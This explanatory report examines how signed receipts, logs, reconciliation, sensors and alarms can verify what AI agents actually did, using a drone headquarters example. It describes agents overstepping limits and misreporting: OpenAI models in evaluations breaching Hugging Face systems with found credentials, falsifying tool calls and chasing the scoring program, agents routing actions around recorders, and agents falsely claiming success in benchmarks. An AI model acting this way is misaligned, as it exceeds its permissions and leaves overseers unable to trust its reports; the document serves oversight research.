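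Keita and Homan also require completeness "by construction", meaning that a designated action cannot take effect before its entry is in the log. Telling the agent to log its own actions doesn't qualify, because a bug or a compromised host could skip the entry. In K-Veritas, their software, a recorder at the point where tool calls leave the agent writes each entry before it releases the call. The definition also requires the entry to include the action's output, which doesn't exist until the call has run. A working system would have to add the output afterwards, and a crash in between would leave a call with no recorded output.

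### What the chosen class leaves out

The guarantee is only as broad as D. The table shows what three possible classes would cover at the headquarters.

| Class of actions | What gets an entry | What can happen without one |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to aircraft | The agent's order to send drone 7 to area B | A message telling a patrol that drone 7 is watching area B |
| All tool calls | The order, the message, and a call that starts a script | Orders that the script sends an hour later |
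| All traffic leaving the agent's machine | The script's orders too | A change to a map file stored on that machine |

A log can therefore satisfy the definition and still omit the action that mattered. The definition also covers only executed actions, so an order the gateway refused needs an entry only if D counts the attempt as an action.

K-Veritas has an outside service sign D at the start of each session, so the host can't narrow the class after an incident. The signature doesn't show that the class was sensible, so the headquarters has to read D before relying on the log.

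Even when the class of actions to record is well chosen, an action can go unrecorded because it took a route that no recorder covers or because the recorder failed. The log may also fail to return a receipt that exists. These gaps look the same to someone who finds no receipt, but they have different remedies.

### Routes that no recorder watches

If the drone control service issues receipts but a maintenance console that can also redirect aircraft does not, an agent with the console's password could move drone 7 and leave the log empty. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and acknowledges that Sello does not prevent it. The principal cannot tell whether the agent did nothing or acted through a system that issues no receipts.

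The direct remedy is to close the other routes. The gateway holds the control service's password and never gives it to the agent, and both the service and the console accept connections only from the gateway, so every order has to pass through the recorder. This assumes that the headquarters knows all the routes and that the agent cannot obtain another credential. The second assumption can fail. In a July 2026 incident, an agent found working credentials for another company's systems exposed on the internet, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

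The recorder also has to be outside the agent's control. Keita and Homan concede that software like theirs cannot withstand someone who controls the operating system it runs on. Their claim of completeness by construction therefore holds only while the agent lacks that control.

### Recorders that fail or fall behind

A Sello service signs and submits its receipt only after acting, and Figuera recommends submitting it in the background so the agent doesn't have to wait. If the control service crashes after redirecting the drone but before submitting the receipt, the log will have no record of the action.

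K-Veritas does the reverse and records an order before the agent sends it, so a crash can leave an entry for an order that never went out. This is the safer error if the aim is a complete record, because an investigator can follow up a doubtful entry but not a missing one. The drawback is that the agent can't work when the recorder is broken.

Sequence numbers can reveal a missing receipt. If the control service numbers its receipts and the inspection office has 41, 42 and 44, the office knows that 43 is missing. Sello has no field for such a number, although a service could add one. The service must assign the number before it acts, since a crash between the action and the numbering would otherwise leave no gap in the sequence. Two copies of the service running at the same time must share a counter or keep separate sequences. Numbers can't reveal a loss at the end of a sequence. If receipt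 45 disappears and no later one arrives, the sequence up to 44 looks complete.

Regular entries that report no activity solve this last problem. Every ten minutes, the control service could sign a statement that it has received no orders since number 44. Figuera outlines a similar idea but has not built it. The agent's token would name certain services that must issue "heartbeat" receipts at fixed intervals, whether or not the agent calls them. A missing heartbeat would suggest that someone had blocked the records. The host could also block the heartbeats, so Figuera proposes sending some directly to the principal as a partial fix. A gap can also have an innocent cause, particularly where links fail or units keep radio silence.

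Figuera presents heartbeats as a way to detect suppression. A missing heartbeat can expose a broken or blocked recorder, but heartbeats would keep arriving if the agent used a route that never had a recorder, such as the maintenance console.

Keita and Homan count whole sessions. A researcher could run an experiment many times, get a valid record for each run, and submit only the best result. K-Veritas therefore registers every run with the signing service when the run ends, even if it failed or was interrupted, and the final record gives the total number of runs. The same method would make it harder for a contractor to run an agent three times and show the headquarters only the session that went well. K-Veritas does not count runs made outside it.

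### Receipts that the log does not return

Inclusion proofs cover only the receipts that the log returns in answer to a query. Figuera gives three ways in which matching receipts can go missing at this stage:

- The log's keeper leaves out a match, deliberately or by accident.
- The log contains the receipt, but the index used to search it does not. Rekor, the public log that Sello uses, doesn't index every field in a receipt's header, so searching by the hash of a token may need extra software.
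- The principal searches one log when the receipt is in another.

Sello does not solve this problem. According to its documentation, its search component finds receipts but does not prove that it has found all of them. Figuera describes three options for principals who need that proof.

One approach is for the log's keeper to sign each list of receipts it returns, along with a statement that the list is complete for the log at a given size. The keeper can still sign a false statement, but if an omitted receipt later turns up, the principal can use the signed statement as evidence against the keeper. An honest keeper could also sign an incomplete list if its index is missing entries.

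A principal who downloads the whole log doesn't need to trust the answer. If the keeper left out even one entry, the Merkle root recomputed from the download will not match the one the witnesses countersigned. The principal can then search the readable headers for the token's hash without using the keeper's index. Figuera notes that this takes a lot of resources.

The remaining option is to send every receipt to several independent logs and search them all, so that hiding a receipt requires every log's operator to cooperate. This assumes the service submits to all of them. Each Sello receipt names one log in its signed header, and the principal rejects a receipt that comes from any other log, so the service would have to sign a separate copy for each one. Sello's rule for duplicates would then merge the copies.

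None of these options helps if the service never submitted the receipt.

### Twelve calls and fourteen receipts

Reconciliation compares the sender's list of actions with the receiver's. Suppose the runtime at the headquarters logged 12 calls between 14:00 and 15:00, while the services issued 14 receipts under the agent's token for the same hour. Matching each call to a receipt by service, type of action, input hash and time gives a different result from comparing the totals, which would suggest that two actions are missing from the runtime's log.

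| Service | Calls in the runtime's log | Receipts | Matched pairs | Calls without a receipt | Receipts without a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone control | 5 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Weather | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Map database | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 14 | 11 | 1 | 3 |

There are four discrepancies, not two, because the missing weather receipt offsets one of the extra receipts. Equal totals could also hide discrepancies, since one missing entry on each side would cancel out.

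The extra map receipt is harmless. It has the same input hash as another receipt from three seconds earlier. The connection had timed out, so the runtime sent the request again but logged both attempts as one call. Sello would not merge the two receipts automatically, because their times differ.

The weather call may have no receipt because the request was lost on the way, the service answered but failed to issue a receipt, or the runtime logged a call it never sent. If the runtime's log contains a plausible forecast as the reply, the service probably answered. A gap in the service's sequence numbers would also support the explanation that it answered without issuing a receipt.

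The serious discrepancy is the two extra drone receipts, which record orders at 14:47 and 14:52 to move drone 4 to area C and back. The runtime's log contains neither order. A script that the agent started earlier may have sent them, or the agent may have found a way around the runtime. Another program, or a thief, may also have used the same token. The receipts show that the control service signed for two orders under this agent's authorisation, but not which program sent them. The headquarters would next check the gateway's log and the network records of the agent's machine for 14:47.

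Figuera discusses this kind of comparison as a future use of Sello. He writes that if an agent's log contains a call that no receipt supports, either the agent is lying or the service is colluding. This is too strong, because a lost receipt produces the same mismatch, as the weather example shows. He doesn't discuss receipts with no matching call, which are the ones that reveal an action missing from the agent's log.

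Reconciliation works only if both lists cover the same class of actions over the same period. A call sent at 14:59:59 may have a receipt from 15:00:01, so the checker has to look slightly beyond the hour. The lists must also come from separate recorders, and a person or system with no stake in the result should compare them. Public documents seldom show whether such a checker exists. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 papers and other documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of the agents' activity, but only 4 clearly showed that whatever checked the work was independent of the agent. Some systems may have checks that their developers have not published.

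Comparing the two lists cannot reveal an action missing from both. If the agent had moved drone 4 through the maintenance console, the runtime's list and the control service's list could still have matched on every call.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models gained access to parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations and acted against the goals of their tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Investigators could compare records from both companies, although the records were incomplete.

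Hugging Face, the target of the intrusion, detected it itself, as its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts how OpenAI discovered its own responsibility. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. A record is of little use if nobody examines it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier warning signs that its models were exploiting security flaws, but missed them or failed to act on them.

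Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters, between 9 and 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company describing these as the actions it was able to recover, so the true number may be higher. Brian Kuan, interviewed for *halo-record*, gave a second-hand account of the same report, saying that Hugging Face could retrieve only some of the agent's logs. The company had found these logs on a code sandbox the agent had used. Its count therefore depends on records from the agent's side, which a more careful attacker might have erased.

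Hugging Face also reported no bulk extraction from its databases. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach points out that this finding covers only the machines and logs the company examined, so it doesn't prove that no data left.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated from OpenAI's side with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave the investigators transcripts of individual agents and a copy of an unauthorised message board, where about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. To measure gaps in the transcripts, METR drew random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one.

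OpenAI selected the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Message tracing indicated that they contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI later supplied a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. In a new sample of 100 messages, METR traced 93 to a specific tool call and another six to an agent but not to the exact action. It estimated that the transcripts now covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This test could not measure the activity of agents that never used the board.

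Some of the activity was missing because an agent's working environment had reset to an earlier state, erasing part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it. The messages stayed on the board. One agent mentioned in its reasoning that it had found messages it had written but did not remember sending. A background program posted another message about three and a half hours after the transcript ended. METR found the tool call that had started the program, but the transcript had no entry for the message. The script in the drone example poses the same problem.

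Agents had also falsified some tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, so the record of what ran or what was returned was wrong. METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind but could not rule out better-hidden ones. These transcripts therefore fell short of agent nonrepudiation in accuracy as well as completeness.

The records from both sides show that activity peaked on 11 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 7,677 of the reconstructed actions took place that day. Traffic on the message board peaked on the same date. The totals cannot be reconciled, because one counts actions and the other counts messages and files. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that, for a closer comparison, it had worked with the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to check its understanding of what the models had done in both companies' networks.

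Hugging Face's investigators inferred that the agent wanted to steal the solutions to its test. METR's investigators could read the agents' reasoning, and concluded instead that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scoring program worked. This conclusion is not certain either, because METR had to rely heavily on AI models to analyse the transcripts and considered those models often unreliable. But the reasoning gave METR direct evidence about purpose that a log of actions alone would not contain.

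### What an absent receipt means

How much an absent receipt proves depends on how often real actions leave none. Let m be the probability that an action of the relevant kind produces no receipt that the checker can find. If forged receipts are not a concern, an action that never happened also produces none. Then:

odds that the action happened, given no receipt = odds before looking × m

Suppose an inspector starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the order for drone 7 went out. If only one sent order in 100 leaves no receipt, finding no receipt lowers that chance to about 1%. If half of all sent orders leave no receipt, the chance falls only to 33%.

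An action is unlikely to go unrecorded if the agent could act only through the recorded route, the recorder was running, and the log returned all its records. In that case, a missing receipt is strong evidence that the agent's report "drone re-tasked" is false. It is much weaker evidence if the agent could also have used an unrecorded route, such as the maintenance console.

An estimate of m from ordinary losses does not apply to an agent that is trying to avoid the recorder. The control service might lose one receipt in 100 through crashes and failed connections, but an agent that deliberately used the console would never leave a receipt. If someone suspects the agent of secretly moving drone 4, the lack of a receipt from the control service should count as almost no evidence that it didn't, until the headquarters has ruled out the console.

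## Does a receipt show that a physical action happened?

A valid receipt from the drone control service doesn't show where the aircraft is, because the flight takes place outside the service's software. At least six stages lie between the order and a completed search, and each can fail after the previous one has succeeded.

| Stage | Record that covers it | What can still go wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
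| The agent sends the command | Logs of the runtime and gateway | The control service refuses the order |
| The control service accepts it | The service's signed receipt | The radio link drops the command |
| The aircraft receives it | An acknowledgement from the flight computer | A control surface jams |
| The motors and control surfaces move | Readings from sensors attached to them | Headwind or low fuel forces the aircraft to turn back |
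| The aircraft reaches area B | Position in the telemetry, or a radar track from the ground | The camera points the wrong way |
| The aircraft searches area B | Imagery, with the camera's position and direction for each picture | An analyst overlooks what the pictures show |

The first three stages consist of messages, so signatures work well there. If the flight computer signs an acknowledgement that includes the order's number, and nobody else has its key, the command must have reached it. From the fourth stage on, the event is a movement, which a sensor has to measure. A signature can only protect that measurement from later changes.

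The control service's receipt also can't be evidence of anything that happens after the service signs it. Suppose area B is 12 km away and the drone flies at 72 km/h. If the service signs the receipt at 14:32, the drone arrives at 14:42 at the earliest, so the receipt can't be evidence of the arrival. A system that issues one receipt per tool call would need another call, such as a position query at 14:45, to get a record of the arrival.

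"Searched" also needs a definition before anyone can check it. If the camera sees a strip 400 metres wide, the drone can cover at most 28.8 square kilometres an hour. If area B measures 20 square kilometres, a full search takes about 42 minutes, until 15:24. If the agent reports at 14:50 that the drone has searched area B, the drone cannot have finished a full search, even though the telemetry correctly places it there.

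### The valve at Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, is a well-known case of confusing a command with its effect. On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened, as designed.

Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close. The control system cut the power to the solenoid, the electromagnet that operated the valve, but the valve stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the power was off. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

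The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons of cooling water, more than a third of the system's capacity, escaped through it and another outlet. A backup valve could have stopped the leak, and the accident would have remained minor if the operators had known to close it.

The light was working correctly. If the panel had produced a signed receipt with the text "valve power off, 04:00:49", the receipt would have been authentic, unaltered and true. The operators would still have made the same mistake.

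Other instruments did show evidence of the leak. Pressure in the cooling system kept falling, but the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the pressure, was rising. The operators had been trained to keep the system from filling completely, so they trusted the water level and cut back the emergency water supply. They also had to deal with about 100 alarms within minutes.

### Measuring the result instead of the command

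After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted an action plan that called for every licensed plant and every applicant to show the position of these valves in the control room, as described in NRC's *Task IID Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*. The regulations listed in NRC's *References and Guidance* include a requirement for "direct indication" of valve position.

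One way to meet the requirement is to detect the sound of steam flowing through the valve, using microphone-like sensors attached to the outside of the valve or a nearby pipe. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, tested such sensors on six types of valve under simulated plant conditions in *Acoustic monitoring of relief valve position*. The sound level was 100 to 1,000 times greater with the valve open than with it closed. The sensor has no connection to the command, so it would still detect steam flowing through a valve that stuck open after the power went off.

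A record of a physical action must therefore come from a measurement of its result. A simple test is whether the record would look different if the action had failed. The light at Three Mile Island fails this test, and so does a drone control service that logs "success" when it sends an order.

An indicator can have a good track record without showing whether the physical action happened. Renberger (1980), in *Comments On Safety / Relief Valve Position Monitors*, a letter to the NRC from a utility in Washington State, counted five known cases of a relief valve failing to close in about 230 operations in pressurised water reactors. A light that showed only the command sent to the valve would have been right about 98% of the time, but wrong whenever a valve stuck, which is when the operators needed it.

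Renberger wanted looser equipment standards than the NRC had proposed, but agreed that operators needed a direct indication and that indirect ones could mislead. Renberger also acknowledged in the letter that heat and radiation could change how the sensors behave over time, and recommended a basic check every 24 hours, a functional test every 31 days and a calibration at least every 18 months.

A measurement can still be wrong. In 1985, NRC staff searched plants' incident reports for valves that appeared open when closed, or closed when open. They judged such errors too rare to justify changing how the NRC interpreted its rules. So a measured result can be good evidence without being certain, as long as someone keeps testing the sensor.

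### Forged success responses in software

Agents that operate websites make a mistake similar to the one at Three Mile Island. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* presents BreakingWeb, a benchmark in which agents attempt 519 tasks twice, once on a normal website and once on a version the researchers have tampered with. The researchers run the websites themselves, so they can score each attempt by the final state of the server's data rather than by the agent's claims.

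In one kind of tampering, software between the page and the server returns a forged success message and leaves the data unchanged. The agent mentioned earlier, which accepted such a message without checking the order, ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and was trying to return a purchase to a shop. It declared the task finished at its fifth step, although it completed the same task on the normal version of the site.

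Six agents made 504 attempts with forged success messages and failed 70% of them, with failure rates from 62% to 94% depending on the model. The forgery did not cause all of these failures, since the six agents' average failure rate was about 44% on the normal websites. Their average across all kinds of tampering was about 67%, so forged messages did only slightly more damage than tampering in general.

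In 75% of classified failures across all kinds of tampering, the agents declared the run finished although a required change was missing. Depending on the agent, 54–85% of the runs it declared finished had failed. On a subset of 140 tasks, human participants' first-attempt success rate fell by 10.0 percentage points, compared with an average of 22.9 points for the agents on the full set. The benchmark tested older models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and does not show how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 would do.

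Signed receipts would stop this forgery, because software between the page and the server does not have the server's key. They would not help if the server signed "success" and then failed to save the change. In both cases, the agent or a checker can find the error by rereading the order's status after the action.

### Why a database row is stronger evidence

Rereading the state works so well in software because the record can be the effect itself. If the agent's task is to reserve airspace over area B, and the reservation is a row in the airspace office's database, then anyone who reads that row sees the reservation directly, without relying on a sensor.

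The checker still has to read the right database, and read it late enough, because a copy may be out of date and a program may undo a change a moment after making it. A receipt for the write is weaker evidence than the row itself, because the service could issue the receipt before saving the data. But a checker can resolve these doubts by reading the row again, and two honest readings of the same row will agree exactly.

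Nobody can read the drone's position in this way. Every record of it is a measurement, with a margin of error and a chance that the sensor has failed or that someone has fed it a false signal. A second reading is a new measurement, taken after the drone has moved. If the drone is close to the boundary between areas A and B, a 50-metre error could make the record show it on the wrong side.

The two kinds of evidence are easy to confuse because one sentence can describe both actions. The control service probably keeps its own table of assignments, with a row that links drone 7 to area B. If "drone re-tasked" means that the assignment has changed, the row proves it. But an operator about to send a patrol will probably take it to mean that the drone is on its way or already there, and the row doesn't prove either. As a record of what the aircraft did, the row has the same weakness as the light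 at Three Mile Island.

### How well agents judge physical results in simulation

An agent that controls a robot could look at the result and report what it sees. Two studies tested this in simulation, where a hidden program has access to the exact state of the simulated world.

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 short tasks in simulated houses, such as turning on a lamp or checking whether a door was open. The models saw only pictures from their own viewpoint, and no signal confirmed that a movement had worked. They had to end each task with a report such as "success", "fail", "open" or "off". The study has two scores, one for whether the world ended in the required state and one that also requires a correct report.

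The two scores can differ greatly. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each reached the required state in about 40% of tasks. Doubao-Seed-1.8 also reported it correctly in 37.1% of all tasks, but InternVL3.5-38B did so in only 17.4%. InternVL3.5-38B often completed a task but kept moving around until it ran out of steps, instead of reporting that it was done. A check of its reports alone would have missed these completed tasks.

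Other models made the opposite error. The final report contradicted the state of the world in 54.0% of tasks for GPT-5.4, 24.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 69.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. In the ten models that Chen and colleagues analysed in detail, 65–88% of the false reports of success came when the agent had made no progress towards the goal.

The researchers then added two signals after each action, one for an object out of reach and one for a blocked path. These resemble the feedback a real robot gets from its joints and motors, and they cover an intermediate stage, like the actuator readings in the drone example. With the signals, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the required state 13.9 percentage points more often, and its false reports fell by 9.2 points. GPT-5.4's false reports fell by only 3.6 points and still occurred in more than half of its tasks.

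Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 points, but tasks that ended with no report rose by 8.5 points, and tasks with both the right result and a correct report rose by only 0.9 points. Giving an agent better records of its movements doesn't ensure that it will report the outcome correctly, so the operator should be able to see those records directly.

The second study, *CodeActionBench*, had agents write programs to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking objects or passing them between hands. An earlier section showed how often three of the set-ups falsely claimed success. The table shows how often those three correctly reported a failure.

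| Set-up | Failed attempts | Correctly reported as failed | Ended without a claim | Correct share of the claims made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 14 (70.0%) | 3 | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Claude Opus 5, benchmark's own software | 38 | 14 (36.8%) | 11 | 14 of 27 (52%) |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 41 | 12 (29.3%) | 18 | 12 of 23 (52%) |

The attempts without a claim all ended because the agent reached a limit on time or tool calls. When the two Opus set-ups made a claim about a failed attempt, they were right about half the time, so the gap between 36.8% and 29.3% comes more from interrupted attempts than from worse judgement. Astra did better, but with only 17 claims its exact rate is uncertain.

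The study also measured how often the robot's arm reached the places a task required and how often it achieved the intermediate results. All nine set-ups did better on places than on results. Astra reached 87.3% of the places and achieved 76.0% of the results, while GPT-5.6 Sol managed 43.6% and 22.3%. In 122 of the 491 failed attempts across all set-ups, the arm got to the right region but the agent did not complete that step or later undid it. In each of those attempts, a log of arm positions would have looked right at that point, just as telemetry would for a drone that circled area B with its camera pointing at the sky.

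Neither study tested physical robots. In both, the simulator stores the position of every object as data, so the researchers could check the agents' reports directly, as they could with a database row. A headquarters operating real robots or drones would have no such record and would have to rely on sensors.

### What a signed sensor reading proves

A sensor can sign its own readings if its manufacturer builds a private key into it. Each signed reading would contain the measured value, the time, the sensor's identifier and a running number that exposes repeated or missing readings.

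The protection a signature gives depends on which device holds the key. If the navigation receiver sends unsigned numbers to the flight computer and the flight computer signs them, an intruder in the flight computer can change the numbers before signing. If the receiver itself signs them, the intruder can only block the readings or pass them on.

But the key authenticates the reading and not the scene in front of the sensor. Each of these situations would produce a valid signature:

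- A transmitter near the aircraft sends counterfeit satellite navigation signals. The receiver calculates a position in area B from them and signs it, while the aircraft is still over area A.
- A technician moves the camera registered to drone 7 onto drone 4. The pictures are genuine, but they show what drone 4 saw.
- An engineer attaches a position sensor to the motor that drives a control surface. When the linkage between them breaks, the sensor records the motor turning while the surface stays still.
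- An opponent parks a dummy vehicle in area B, and the camera signs an accurate picture of it.

Relying on the sensor in the broken linkage example repeats the mistake at Three Mile Island. The sensor does measure something physical, but the mistake is the same because it measures a cause of the result instead of the result itself.

Signing still makes deception harder. Editing a file is no longer enough to fake drone 7's arrival, so someone would have to get to the aircraft, transmit false signals or build a decoy. A checker can also test signed readings against physical limits. If one reading places the drone in area A at 14:32 and the next places it 12 km away at 14:34, it would have had to fly at 360 km/h. For a drone that cruises at 72 km/h, at least one of the readings must be wrong, even if both signatures are valid.

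### When a second sensor adds information

A second sensor helps if it is unlikely to be wrong at the same time as the first. Suppose that both sensors reliably place the drone in area B whenever it is there. Then, if both readings place it there:

odds that the drone is elsewhere = odds before looking × p₁ × p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that the first sensor shows area B when the drone is elsewhere, and p₂ is the probability that the second sensor makes the same error when the first has made it. The value of the second sensor depends on p₂, which may be much higher than that sensor's ordinary error rate.

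Suppose an inspector starts with a 10% chance that the drone is not in area B, and the first sensor's error rate, p₁, is 1 in 50. The first sensor's reading lowers that chance to about 0.2%. If a second sensor has the same error rate and fails independently, its reading lowers the chance further, to about 0.004%. If the second sensor instead repeats four out of five of the first one's errors, the chance stays at about 0.2%.

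The same formula applies to the light at Three Mile Island. It would have shown "power off" whether the valve closed or stuck, so its p₁ was 1 and it did not change the odds. A second light on the same circuit would not have changed them either.

The table applies the idea to pairs of records for drone 7.

| Pair of records | Fault that could affect both | What the second one adds |
|---|---|---|
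| Aircraft's telemetry and the control service's map display | Any error in the telemetry, because the map only redraws it | Nothing |
| Two satellite navigation receivers on the aircraft | Counterfeit signals | Protection if one receiver breaks |
| Navigation receiver and camera | An intruder in the flight computer, if it signs for both | A check against landmarks on the ground |
| Navigation receiver and ground radar | A wrong boundary for area B on the headquarters' map | A measurement made without the aircraft's help |

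The best second sensor measures a different quantity, by a different method, from a different place. It should also have its own power supply, software and key. For valves, Renberger recommended powering the position monitor separately from the backup methods, such as temperature or water level, so that one failure could not remove every indication at once. If an owner might lie, the sensors also need separate owners, since collusion can defeat any number of sensors.

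As with missing receipts, error rates from normal operation do not apply when someone is trying to deceive the sensors. Two navigation receivers of different makes may rarely fail at the same time, but a counterfeit signal could mislead both, which would bring p₂ close to 1. Ground radar would then provide much stronger evidence than a third receiver, because it does not rely on the navigation signal.

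A second sensor is also useful when it disagrees with the first, because at least one of them must be wrong. Someone then has to know how to respond. At Three Mile Island, the falling pressure and the rising water level supported opposite conclusions, and the operators relied on the wrong reading. The headquarters could set a rule in advance that if the radar track and the aircraft's own position differ by more than 500 metres, the display shows area B as unwatched until someone finds out why.

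## What do receipts cost the people and systems that use them?

The cryptography in a receipt takes very little processor time. Figuera timed his own implementation of Sello on a laptop that was also doing other work. A service needed about 0.45 milliseconds (ms) to create a receipt, and the principal needed about 0.28 ms to verify one. Only about one receipt in a hundred took longer than 1.5 ms to create. A service handling 1,000 calls a second would spend a little under half of one processor core's time creating receipts.

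Each receipt takes up 467 bytes, however large the action, so 100,000 receipts need about 47 megabytes. A principal can check them all in about 32 seconds. In a log of a million entries, each receipt's inclusion proof would add 20 hashes, bringing the total for the 100,000 receipts to about 111 megabytes.

The headquarters also has to keep the requests and replies that the hashes were made from, and these usually take up far more space than the receipts. If each request and its reply averaged 20 kilobytes together, 100,000 calls would take up 2 gigabytes, more than 40 times as much as the receipts.

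Figuera's test used a mock log inside the same program, so the timings don't include network delay or the wait for a real log to add the entry. They also leave out key management.

Comparing receipts with what the agent claimed takes longer than signing them. Sauron takes 30 seconds to check each run, so checking 1,000 runs a day one after another would take more than eight hours.

### Why people can read only the exceptions

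After the July intrusion, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions. *halo-record* points out that reading one a minute would take 293 hours, or twelve days without a break. In eight-hour shifts, a person would need 37 working days to read what the agent did in five days. Software therefore has to compare the records, and people can look only at the cases it flags.

People may still miss errors even if they read everything. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of steps with summaries in between, participants missed small errors that had large effects. With a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

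### How many alarms would be right?

Suppose agents at the headquarters make 1,000 reports and 50 are false, a rate similar to the roughly 7% in Advani's customer-service runs. On planted errors, Basu measured a 91% detection rate and a 4% false-alarm rate. At those rates, a check would catch about 45 of the false reports and miss about 5. It would also flag 38 of the 950 true reports, so only 45 of its 83 alarms, or 54%, would be correct.

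The table repeats the calculation for more honest and less honest agents.

| False reports per 1,000 | Caught | Missed | True reports flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 39 | 32% |
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 38 | 54% |
| 200 | 182 | 18 | 32 | 85% |

As agents improve, a larger share of the alarms are false, because real errors become rarer while the number of false alarms hardly changes. If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, 83 alarms take about seven hours, including three hours on reports that turn out to be true. Investigating all 1,000 reports would take 83 hours.

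Computer security teams have for years handled alerts that rarely correspond to successful attacks. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. About 0.01% of these, or 2 to 13 a day, corresponded to successful attacks. Another 49% correctly matched the activity they were meant to detect, but that activity had a legitimate business reason.

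Receipts would produce many harmless alerts like the one for the repeated map request in the earlier reconciliation example. Security teams often respond to such alerts by permanently narrowing the rule that raised them. The headquarters could, for example, ignore any second receipt with the same input within five seconds. That would stop the harmless alerts, but it would also stop any warning about an agent that really sent the same order twice.

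### How people respond when half the alarms are false

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate they expected them to be true. If an operator did this with the 83 alarms above, choosing at random which to investigate, she would investigate about 25 of the 45 false reports that the check had caught. The other 20 or so would get through, along with the five that the check missed, making up about half of all the false reports.

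People do much better when they can check an alarm. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had students run a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm system flagged faulty containers. In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms. Among the 35 people for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. This was reasonable because they lost as many points for a miss as for a false alarm, but at the headquarters, missing a false report could lead to deaths.

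In the second experiment, participants could look up the container's real condition, which took about eight seconds. Nobody ignored nearly all the alarms any more, even when 90% were false, and most people checked most alarms. As a result, they got less done on their other task, which was arithmetic. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, they completed about 61 orders on average, compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

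Making the check take about 14 seconds had little effect on how people responded, but giving them another task did have an effect. Operators should therefore be able to open the agent's claim, the receipt and the original instruction directly from the alarm, and should have time to read them. The participants were students working for small payments, so the exact rates may not hold for trained staff.

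Unflagged reports are harder to deal with. In the example, the check would leave 917 reports unflagged, of which 912 would be true. In the first experiment, when between 86% and 98% of the "all clear" signals were correct, every participant left nearly all of them alone. Operators would probably treat the 917 reports the same way, so they would be unlikely to discover the five false ones.

How people use alarms depends on more than the alarms' reliability. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable. Some earlier driving experiments also found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates.

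People can also use a good system too little. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) gave participants an aid that was right 90% of the time and better at the task than they were. They still overruled it too often. They used it better when told after each decision whether they had been right. But feedback did not stop other participants from relying too much on an aid that was worse than they were. The headquarters could tell operators how each alarm turned out, but someone would have to find that out first.

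### Does a "verified" label replace people's own checking?

*Verified, not generated* (2026) studied a university course in which experts had checked AI-generated study materials and labelled them as verified. Students' accounts suggest that they relied on the label instead of checking the materials themselves. They trusted the person behind the label, whom they knew from tutorials, more than the AI model. People may trust a label less when software assigns it.

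Based on earlier research on automation, the study predicts that the label could make students less careful, especially if it stays in use after the checking behind it has become superficial. The study did not measure this effect. At the headquarters, "verified" might at first mean that radar had placed drone 7 over area B but, after a software update, mean only that a receipt existed. A display that read "radar: over area B at 14:45" would be harder to misunderstand.

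Users of AI agents described a similar habit in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026). After repeated successes, they saw less reason to keep checking, and some looked only at surface signs, such as whether the agent had finished. Some did this deliberately for unimportant tasks, but users did not always notice when their supervision had become inadequate. An operator who sees hundreds of correct reports for every undetected false one would have the same reasons to stop checking.

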